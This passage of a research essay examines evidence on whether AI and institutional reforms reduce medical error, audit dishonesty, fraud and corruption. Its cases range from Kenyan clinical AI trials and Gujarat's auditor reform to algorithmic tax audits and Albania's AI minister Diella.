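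*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI improved patients' outcomes at Penda, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured AI, at about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. Reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better.

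The two studies' results are more compatible than *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026) suggests when it presents them as different results for the same tool. Reviewers in the first study judged that roughly half of all visits involved a treatment error, yet treatment failed for only about one patient in fifty. Most people who go to a clinic with a cough recover regardless of what is written in their notes. If AI cut failures by the same 13% as errors, it would prevent fewer than three failures per 1,000 patients, too few for this trial to detect. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

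The trial also shows that much of the benefit was lost because officers, like the judges who overrode risk scores, often rejected advice that would have helped. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 20%, partly followed 57% and ignored the rest, and the experts thought most of these decisions were unjustified. This time the researchers added no incentives to use the tool. GPT-4o is an old model now, and its successors would give better advice, but that would help little if officers didn't follow it.

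The AI cost four cents a patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Even a small benefit to patients would justify that cost. Penda had also improved considerably before it used AI. In 2019 and 2020 it built simple reminders for common conditions into its records system and also ran other quality programmes. Within a year, staff followed national guidelines in over 90% of cases, compared with about 40% nationally. Penda wanted AI because the reminders covered few conditions, but any clinic without such reminders should probably add them first.

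### Doctors, AI or both

Nobody has run a large trial comparing patients treated by AI alone with patients treated by doctors. Researchers have instead given AI and doctors the same written cases. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 American doctors to diagnose difficult cases and gave half the doctors access to GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who consulted it failed to use much of what it could have contributed.

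AI helped more when the task was choosing a treatment. In a 2025 trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Written cases favour AI because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record. Peter Brodeur and colleagues ran a harder test with unedited records from a Boston emergency department, and OpenAI's o1 model still gave better second opinions than two experienced doctors. These models are far behind those of late 2026, so AI's lead on this kind of task has almost certainly grown.

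In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of what they had seen themselves. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist rather than have them work together. The Swedish trial did this in part by letting software decide which scans needed a second person.

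### Do doctors lose the skill?

Hartzog and Silbey predict that people who let AI make judgements for them will lose the ability to make those judgements themselves. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen, but the doctor decides what to remove.

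Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it or not depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced specialists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

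Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A trial run only after AI was introduced would have compared this with the 22.4% found without it, and AI would have appeared to improve detection. Compared with the same doctors' results before AI was introduced, 25.3% would look like a small decline, though the difference could be due to chance. If Budzyń and colleagues are right, some of the many trials that favour AI in colonoscopy used a comparison group whose performance AI had already made worse.

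But skill loss may not be the cause. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free time to see patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one. Doctors with nearly twice as many patients may simply have looked less carefully, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. The later patients were also somewhat younger. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change, so anything the doctors missed was mostly small.

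Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found no such decline at a Japanese hospital. Their *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* followed 4,712 patients over three years, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better even without the AI. Oddly, doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers attribute this to unmeasured differences between the patients and agree that studies of skill loss vary too much for a firm conclusion. Both studies are observational. The Polish study is a good reason to keep testing doctors without AI, but a weak reason to withdraw the AI.

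The Kenyan tool, AI Consult, may also have taught its users something. Over the first study, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who saw the warnings, and stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't. AI Consult responds after the officer writes something down, whereas the colonoscopy system points out the growth while the doctor is still looking. It seems plausible that people learn more when their own attempts are corrected. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last without the tool.

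### AI against training

Colonoscopy also allows a rough comparison between AI and reform, because studies of both measure the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised that share by 8.1 percentage points. Michał Kamiński and colleagues (2016) tested a course for the heads of Polish screening centres with poor detection rates. Detection rates rose by 7.1 points among those who took the course and by 4.2 among those who only received feedback on their results, so the course added about three points.

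On these figures, AI has the larger effect. But the course was compared with another reform, while AI was compared only with ordinary practice, which the Polish study suggests AI may have weakened. Feedback and training also improve how doctors perform without the software. No trial has directly compared the two approaches. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a US guideline makes no recommendation for or against the AI, largely because finding more small growths may not prevent many cancers.

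The other results can't be ranked, because the 23% fall in errors with I-PASS handovers and the 13% fall with AI Consult come from studies with different patients, definitions of error and designs. To compare the two remedies fairly, a hospital would have to assign some wards to each and count the same types of injury in all of them.

### Letters to prescribers

Some doctors overprescribe dangerous drugs through carelessness, and others do it criminally. In 2014, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, wrote to about 1,500 doctors who prescribed far more opioids and similar drugs than their peers. Adam Sacarny and colleagues (2016) found that the letters had no detectable effect. They tried again with quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often give to older people with dementia despite its risks. This time, doctors could receive up to three letters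 saying that their prescribing was under review. Over nine months, they prescribed 11% less quetiapine than doctors who got an unrelated letter. The drug, the wording and the number of letters all differed from the first study, so it's impossible to tell which change made the later letters work.

A more personal letter, from the San Diego County medical examiner's office, told doctors that a patient to whom they had prescribed a controlled drug had died of an overdose. Jason Doctor and colleagues (2018) found in a randomised trial that recipients prescribed about 10% less opioid medicine over the next three months.

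Letters like these are unlikely to stop a doctor who sells prescriptions for cash. Florida had many clinics that did this, known as "pill mills". In 2010 and 2011 the state tightened the licensing of pain clinics, stopped most doctors from selling these drugs in their own offices, and joined federal agents in raiding the worst offenders. Alene Kennedy-Hendricks and colleagues (2016) compared overdose deaths in Florida and North Carolina and estimated that the crackdown saved about 1,000 lives in 34 months. The study compares only two states, but the effect is large, and it came from removing the opportunity and prosecuting people.

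### Lawsuits and apologies

The threat of a malpractice suit is a weak incentive for doctors to be careful. A large study of New York hospitals in the 1980s found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence made a claim, so most negligent doctors faced no claim. Michelle Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care.

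Active-duty American soldiers can't sue over their treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) compared the two groups and found that doctors spent about 5% less on hospital patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Liability seems to lead doctors to order extra tests more reliably than it makes patients safer.

Claims may be more useful for finding doctors who need attention. David Studdert and colleagues (2016) found that 1% of American doctors accounted for 32% of the claims that insurers paid over ten years. That figure is retrospective, like the one for police misconduct, but a medical board could still investigate any doctor with several paid claims, and counting them doesn't require AI.

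Some hospitals now tell patients about mistakes and offer compensation before anyone sues. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began doing so in 2001, lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits, according to Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010), though claims were also falling elsewhere in the state. The drop doesn't show that fewer patients were injured, since a generous early offer would reduce lawsuits even if surgeons were as careless as before. Any benefit for safety is probably indirect, because staff who don't fear a lawsuit may be more willing to report what went wrong. That matters mainly for honest errors, since a surgeon who operates drunk or falsifies a record has other reasons to keep quiet.

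### False bills

Billing fraud is the one kind of medical misconduct for which AI already does much of the detection. The software monitors claims, and investigators decide how to respond. Medicare has used predictive software on its claims since 2011. It credited the system with $454 million in savings in the third year, but government auditors certified only about $133 million, or $2.84 for each dollar spent. The figures differ because Medicare does not always keep the money when the software stops a suspicious payment. Shubhranshu Shekhar and colleagues (2023) built a newer detector for hospital bills and found that its top suspects were eight times as likely as randomly chosen hospitals to have faced a federal fraud case. This shows that the software can find known offenders, but not that it led anyone to stop cheating.

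Ordinary audits have stronger evidence behind them. Maggie Shi (2024) studied contractors who checked whether hospitals had admitted patients unnecessarily, and estimated that each dollar Medicare spent on these checks saved it $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from hospitals admitting fewer such patients afterwards, and she found no sign that patients suffered. Her figure isn't directly comparable with the software's $2.84, because hers includes savings from deterrence and the software's largely doesn't. Unnecessary admissions are also often a matter of judgement rather than fraud.

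Ambulance companies in several states used to bill Medicare for driving dialysis patients who could have travelled by car or bus. Paul Eliason and colleagues (2021) compared the effects of prosecutors' lawsuits against such companies with those of a new Medicare rule that required approval before payment for regular rides. The rule cut spending far more than the lawsuits did, and patients' health did not get worse. No study has compared the rule with AI screening of the same claims, so nobody knows which would have stopped more fraud per dollar spent.

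## What makes auditors honest, and does AI find more fraud?

Medicare chooses and pays the contractors who check hospitals' bills, so a contractor who reports a bad bill doesn't lose a customer. Most auditors are less free to report problems. They check an organisation's records for outsiders, such as investors or a regulator, but the organisation usually picks and pays the auditor, and can hire someone more agreeable next time.

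In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts from investors, and both firms collapsed soon afterwards. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an auditor missed a problem or noticed it and kept quiet. AI might help auditors who miss problems, but the best evidence on how to get auditors to report the problems they notice comes from factories in western India.

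### Factories that hire their own auditors

In 1996 the high court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered factories in the more polluting industries to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors needed science or engineering degrees and could lose their licence for a false report, but the factory chose the auditor and bargained over the price.

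Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

From 2009 the researchers and the regulator ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories, about half of which kept the old system. The rest were randomly assigned auditors, and a central fund paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to do the work and make a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched the repeat readings. The more accurate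 half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. The readings for dust in boiler smoke show the auditors' misreporting most clearly. Auditors reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit, and that 73% were just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

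Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. Under the reform, they overstated it by about five points, roughly 80% less.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, describes this in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* as a 28% cut in air and water pollution. Almost all of the improvement was in water, and the small change in air pollution could have been due to chance.

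The dirtiest factories made the cuts in pollution, which fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a reading was only slightly over. The share of readings within the limit therefore hardly rose. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

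### Why the same auditors told the truth

The reform changed what auditors reported without teaching them to measure pollution better. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a reformed factory than at an ordinary one, which differences in skill or character between firms can't explain.

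Incentives can make auditors honest. Under the old system, an auditor who reported a dirty factory risked losing that factory's business, while a reputation for leniency attracted customers. Skipping the measurements also saved money. After the reform, the factory could not dismiss the auditor, the fee did not depend on pleasing the factory, and a false reading had a one-in-five chance of being rechecked.

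The parts of the reform probably depended on one another. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher pay and keep lying. With checks alone, he would still want the factory to rehire him, and a lottery alone would not stop him from taking a bribe. The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. However, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group jumped just as the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect.

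These results are strong, but the old system was a very weak baseline. Each year about 30% of the factories filed no audit, and the dirtiest may have been among them. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they check. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner surroundings.

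The researchers also tested more inspection by the regulator, which was a less efficient remedy. Their grant report, reproduced by the research-funding site Grantome, describes a modest improvement at a high cost. The regulator had to inspect and threaten many factories to get a few to clean up.

Gujarat extended the random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. Software now makes the assignments, a task that doesn't require AI, so neither regulators nor auditors can influence them. Factories pay for their audits under the statewide scheme, but at a fixed price, so the state evidently decided that letting factories pay auditors does less harm than letting them choose auditors and negotiate fees. J-PAL's account gives no figures on audit accuracy since then.

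### Village roads and Brazilian mayors

Government auditors don't depend on the people they audit for business, but they may still take bribes. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether audits work despite this risk in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with public money. Officials could bill for more gravel than they bought, or claim wages for villagers who had worked unpaid. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned before building began that the government would certainly audit them. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%.

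Olken then had engineers dig samples from the finished roads, check local prices and ask villagers what they had earned. He compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that the missing share of spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2% when an audit was certain, although many people considered the audit agency corrupt. Auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so an official who had stolen risked public shame even if nobody prosecuted him.

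Almost a fifth of the money was still missing. The auditors mostly found faulty procedure, which rarely proves theft. In the audited villages, project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, perhaps because hiring relatives is harder to object to than falsifying receipts.

Olken also tried inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the share of money that went missing did not fall measurably on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that involving villagers reduced the missing money only where there was no government audit. Villagers may have left the monitoring to the auditors, which is a reason to test reforms together as well as separately.

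Brazil has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery since 2003. A team of 10 to 15 federal auditors spends a week or two checking accounts and inspecting building work, then publishes its report and sends it to the authorities that can prosecute. The auditors are well paid and hired through a competitive exam. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) found 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. Corruption also fell in neighbouring municipalities that had local media.

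Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal punishment accounts for 72% of the improvement. That figure depends on their model of how mayors behave, but a previous audit did raise the chance of legal action by 20%. The audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, which is what we would expect if the threat of prosecution deters misconduct but not error.

### Inspecting the accountants

After the Enron scandal, the US Congress still let companies hire their own auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved the choice from managers to a committee of independent board members and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

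Inspection seems to make auditors more willing to report bad news. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspect their audit firms, even those auditing companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared these firms with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. Countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial.

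In 2024 the PCAOB still judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits it inspected, down from 46% the year before. It doesn't pick all of those audits at random, and insufficient evidence doesn't mean the accounts were false.

Audit firms have also cheated on the inspections. KPMG, one of the four largest, hired people from the PCAOB who brought or leaked confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Staff then went back and improved their paperwork for those audits. Gujarat's repeat checks avoided this weakness because auditors did not know which readings the colleges would repeat.

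KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for cheating in staff training exams. Some auditors had lowered the pass mark and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right. EY paid $100 million in 2022 after 49 of its staff shared or received answers to ethics exams for accountants, and hundreds more cheated in other courses. The US regulator also found that EY had withheld evidence of the cheating from the regulator's investigators. KPMG's Dutch firm paid $25 million in 2024 for similar cheating, in which its head of auditing took part.

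The cases of auditors sharing answers to ethics exams are a warning about relying on training to make auditors honest, since these auditors knew that cheating was wrong. Sharing exam answers isn't the same as approving false accounts, though.

### AI inside the audit firm

The usual evidence that AI improves audits predates chatbots. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues (2022) used more than 310,000 résumés to estimate how many AI specialists the 36 largest American audit firms employed in the 2010s. Clients of firms that had recently hired more of these specialists were less likely to restate (correct) their published accounts. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI hiring was associated with a 5% lower likelihood of restatement.

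The effect is modest, and it may not all come from AI, because a firm that hires data scientists may be improving in other ways too. Restatements are also an imperfect measure of honesty, because they count only the mistakes that somebody later admits. If an auditor helps a client permanently hide a false figure, there is no restatement to count.

Audit firms could measure how their tools affect the quality of audits better than outsiders can, but none of Britain's six largest formally did so, according to the *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors. The FRC reviewed how these firms approve automated tools, including AI that searches a company's entire ledger for odd transactions. The firms mostly counted how many teams used the popular tools, typically to manage software licences.

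The FRC gathered this evidence in 2024, and firms may have started measuring since. In guidance published alongside the review, the FRC (2025) said that AI tools had "significant potential to enhance audit quality". ICAEW, a British accountants' body, reported in *FRC publishes annual audit firm inspection results* (2025) that quality at the largest firms was improving. But without measurements, nobody can say whether the tools, the inspections or something else caused the improvement.

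By April 2026 the FRC had also issued guidance on generative AI and on "agentic" tools, which carry out several steps by themselves. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, from another accountants' body, notes that using these tools doesn't change who is responsible for an audit's quality, so a firm can't blame the software. The rule is sensible because it gives the firm a reason to check its tools, but its effect depends on inspectors finding bad audits.

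### Choosing whose taxes to check

Tax offices can audit only a small share of returns, so software that chooses better targets could find more evasion with the same staff. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues estimate in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* that replacing the least promising 10% of Italy's audits of the self-employed with ones chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. The estimate comes from a simulation, which has the same problem of missing outcomes as the bail studies.

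Senegal tried selecting tax audits by algorithm in practice, with much worse results. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which inspectors chose half of the country's audits for the year and the rest were selected using a risk score. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits selected by the score, and those audits detected 47% less evasion. They did not reduce corruption either. The score was simple, but Bachas and colleagues estimate that machine learning would have increased detected evasion only moderately. The inspectors seem to have known things about local businesses that the tax office's thin records did not contain.

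Officials don't always have that advantage. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, a study of property tax in the same country, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) attribute officials' weaker performance to limited knowledge rather than collusion with taxpayers. An algorithm is a natural remedy for limited knowledge. Taxpayers who owed the same amount did not mind whether an official or an algorithm had set it.

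Software might replace Brazil's audit lottery. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, trained a program to predict corruption from municipal budgets. In simulations, audits targeted by the program found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits.

But the lottery does more than catch corrupt mayors. It also keeps every mayor from feeling safe, whereas under targeted audits, a mayor who learned which budget items attract auditors could steal through others. Random audits also provide representative data for training and testing the program. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, could build their method for Pakistan's income tax because the country had chosen audits entirely at random in some years. Brazil would probably do best to target some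 of its audits and choose the rest at random.

American tax audits show how a poorly chosen target can lead to discrimination. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated taxpayers' race from names and addresses, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record it. They found that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers.

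The IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others, but Elzayn and colleagues found that choosing the returns with the most unpaid tax would not have produced this disparity. The disparity grew when the selection process focused on wrongly claimed credits or was designed to avoid audits that found nothing.

Which returns an agency audits depends on its aim. In an invented example, one return has a 90% chance of containing a wrongly claimed credit of $2,000, and another has a 50% chance of hiding $20,000 in tax on business income. An agency that wants to avoid fruitless audits picks the first, while one that wants to recover the most tax picks the second, because it would recover $10,000 on average instead of $1,800.

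In September 2023 the head of the IRS, Daniel Werfel, told Congress that the agency would substantially reduce its mail audits of people claiming this credit and some similar ones, and was changing how it selected cases. The remedy began with a better choice of target, as it did with the health-care software that used cost as a stand-in for illness. It also requires staff, because a clerk can question a credit by letter but examining a business's accounts takes a trained auditor. The Treasury's inspector general reported that the IRS had lost about a quarter of its staff by May 2025.

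### An alarm that nobody passes on

AI can find anomalies that a person would miss, but it seems unlikely to make a conflicted auditor report them. If an audit firm's AI flags payments to a supplier that doesn't seem to exist, the auditor still has to question the client, reject a poor excuse and report the problem, and may lose the client for doing so. In Gujarat, the auditors already had the equipment to find the pollution, but many did not use it properly until their incentives changed.

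Auditors may also find a warning from AI easier to dismiss than one from a colleague. In an experiment by Benjamin Commerford and colleagues (2022), auditors saw evidence that a client's estimate was wrong. They proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI than when it came from a human specialist. They may have distrusted the software rather than wanted to please the client, but smaller corrections benefit the client in both cases.

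Public bodies have had more success when the warning goes to someone independent. *Unlocking AI's potential in anti-corruption* (2025), from U4, a Norwegian research centre, describes Alice, a program that checks Brazilian government tenders. Alice alerts auditors, who don't work for the bidders, before officials award the contract. U4 cites a study in which Alice reduced financial losses by 30% in the cases audited.

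Another Brazilian program, Rosie, flagged suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Its evidence was often too weak for prosecutors, and it is no longer active. China's Zero Trust system identified more than 8,700 officials with questionable transactions. The government dropped it to avoid large-scale resistance from officials, some of them powerful.

Stephen Goldsmith and Rose Gill, who both held senior posts in New York's city government, are more hopeful. In Vital City's *Artificial Intelligence, Actual Integrity*, they propose using AI to detect corruption instead of adding rules that slow down honest staff. They cite city tax assessors who took bribes for decades to undervalue buildings, and argue that software could have spotted the low values without the assessors knowing. This claim is plausible, but they don't test it. The software would work by sending evidence to investigators,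 bypassing the assessors.

The strongest argument that technology can fix dishonest reporting is that it can bypass the person with a conflict of interest. Chinese cities used to help report their own air pollution, and their officials had reasons to make it look low. Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022) studied what happened when automatic monitors began sending readings straight to the central government. Reported levels of PM10, a common dust pollutant, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, without anyone having to change the local officials' motives. Officials could still tamper with the monitors, and in Xi'an they stuffed gauze into some of them. The monitors are sensors, not AI, but an AI system that reported to a regulator could have a similar effect if its data were sound.

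Tax offices have long used the same approach without AI. In a Danish experiment, Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) found that people hardly ever evaded tax on income that employers or banks reported directly to the government, but often did on income they reported themselves. A direct report from a bank might also have exposed the German payments company Wirecard earlier. EY approved its accounts for years before it emerged in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its supposed cash did not exist.

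Direct reporting still has to be backed by consequences. Factories in Surat, Gujarat, later installed monitors that sent live readings of their smoke. J-PAL reports that half of 344 such factories then joined a market in which they had to pay for their pollution, and that those factories cut their pollution by 20 to 30% compared with the rest. Both groups had monitors, so the difference came from having to pay.

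Reporting directly to a regulator, without relying on auditors, is harder for company accounts than for smoke emissions. Much of an audit concerns judgements, such as whether a customer will ever pay, and a regulator that received every odd transaction from every company would get more false alarms than it could handle. AI might sort them, but someone independent would have to follow up.

A trial could settle much of this. A regulator could randomly assign auditors to some companies and let others choose their own, then give half the auditors in each group an AI tool. In half of the audits with AI, the tool would also send its warnings to the regulator. Inspectors who didn't know how each audit had been arranged would then recheck a sample of the accounts. If auditors chosen by their clients reported as many of the real problems as assigned auditors did once they had AI, even when the regulator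 got no warnings, the claim that AI can't overcome the conflict of interest would be wrong. If they did so only when the regulator got the warnings too, the improvement would have come from sending them to the regulator, and companies could keep choosing their own auditors.

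## Does AI remove wrongdoing, or move it to those who run the system?

An AI system can't take a bribe, but people still buy it, choose its settings, enter its data and decide what to do about its warnings, and any of them can act corruptly. Officials in Xi'an, for example, falsified air-quality readings by stuffing gauze into the monitors. Displacement occurs when wrongdoing moves from the person a system replaces to someone else, such as those who build it, supply its data or buy it.

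Institutional reforms also displace wrongdoing. Dean Yang's *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (2008) examines a crackdown by Philippine customs on one way of avoiding import duty. Importers used that method less but sent more goods through duty-free export zones, and Yang couldn't rule out that total avoidance stayed the same. Complete displacement seems to be unusual. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in about a quarter of their comparisons, and in about as many, crime fell in places or forms the measure hadn't targeted.

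It matters how much wrongdoing AI moves, and to whom. If software moves the opportunity for bribery from 200 clerks to one system administrator, investigators have only one person to watch, but that person can affect every file.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella a cabinet post responsible for public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts. Rama promised that Diella would make all decisions on tenders and that the tenders would be "100-percent corruption-free" (Dawn, 2025).

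Diella was already a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents, and had helped to issue 36,600 of them. Issuing documents online may well reduce petty bribery, since applicants have no clerk to pay for faster service, but it is a very different task from deciding which company should build a road.

Opposition members of parliament believed that the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but didn't explain how. They banged on their desks until the speaker ended the debate after 25 minutes, then boycotted the vote. The government's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, according to Fortune (2025). On paper, the president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). But sceptics pointed out that the government had given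 no details of human oversight or protection against tampering.

More than a year later, Diella still doesn't decide tenders. Rama presented a new procurement model on 17 November 2026 (*Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve*, 2026). The government's account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, quotes him as saying that work on the new electronic system is about to start and that Diella is "being prepared" for it. It also says that people will continue to make the decisions. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn, apparently 2027, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

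The promise to replace people with AI has therefore become a plan for AI to help them make decisions and do some of the monitoring. Some accounts have given Diella credit too early. Koha's *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times article, mentions a German think tank's view that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial, but it also says that Diella has yet to start assessing bids.

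The plan is fairly sensible. Diella would collect a bidder's details from more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to gather certificates. It would also oversee the technical specifications, the price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. A dishonest official can abuse each of these, for example by writing a specification that only one company's product meets, or setting the ceiling so high that a favoured company can overcharge.

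### The agency behind Diella

The National Agency for Information Society developed Diella and runs e-Albania. Its director and deputy director were placed under house arrest in December 2025, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group, led by two businessmen, that rigged the agency's tenders.

The investigation covers 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated prices, and used threats and violence to make rival companies drop their complaints. The agency handled some of its tenders as state secrets. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), citing a network of investigative reporters,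 also reports alleged kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes.

These are allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true. The lawyer for one of the businessmen says in *Arrestimi i Ergys Agasit, flet avokati Maks Haxhia* (2026) that his client took no part in tenders. An appeal court overturned some of the asset seizures that the prosecutors had obtained. In early November 2026 the former director was still under investigation, and Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that the High Court had replaced her house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report to the police. The case has also grown. By October a former head of the intelligence service was under house arrest, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*

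IntelliNews notes that Diella's own development was not among the tenders under suspicion. Diella had also not taken over any tenders, so the case is not an example of corruption moving from tenders to the people who run the AI. It is still a warning that this could happen, because the people accused of rigging tenders ran the agency that was supposed to provide the system.

Even an incorruptible Diella would have missed part of what the prosecutors describe. If a frightened competitor had withdrawn a complaint while it was scoring bids, Diella would have received a properly completed form and no complaint, and might have correctly picked the best of the remaining bids. It would have had a better chance of detecting inflated prices, by comparing them with what other agencies paid, or a pattern of the same few companies losing to one another. But if the allegations are true, any warnings sent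 to the heads of the agency would have gone first to the suspects.

### Albania's special prosecutors

SPAK, the office investigating the agency, is itself a reform. Albania created it in 2019 as a special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime. It works outside the ordinary chain of prosecutors, and its staff have to accept checks on their bank accounts and communications, which is one way to oversee the investigators themselves.

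SPAK has prosecuted senior officials. In October 2025 it charged the sitting deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, with manipulating the tender for a €190 million tunnel project, according to International IDEA's *SPAK indicts Deputy PM Balluku over alleged tender equality violations* (2025). Kosova.Today's *SPAK dërgon në gjykatë dosjen ndaj ish-zv kryeministres Balluku* (2026) reports that SPAK sent a case against her and 27 others to court in November 2026. Another case concerns a €128 million contract for a waste incinerator in Tirana. Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Sends Tirana Incinerator Case to Trial* (2026) says courts have already convicted a former environment minister and other officials in related proceedings.

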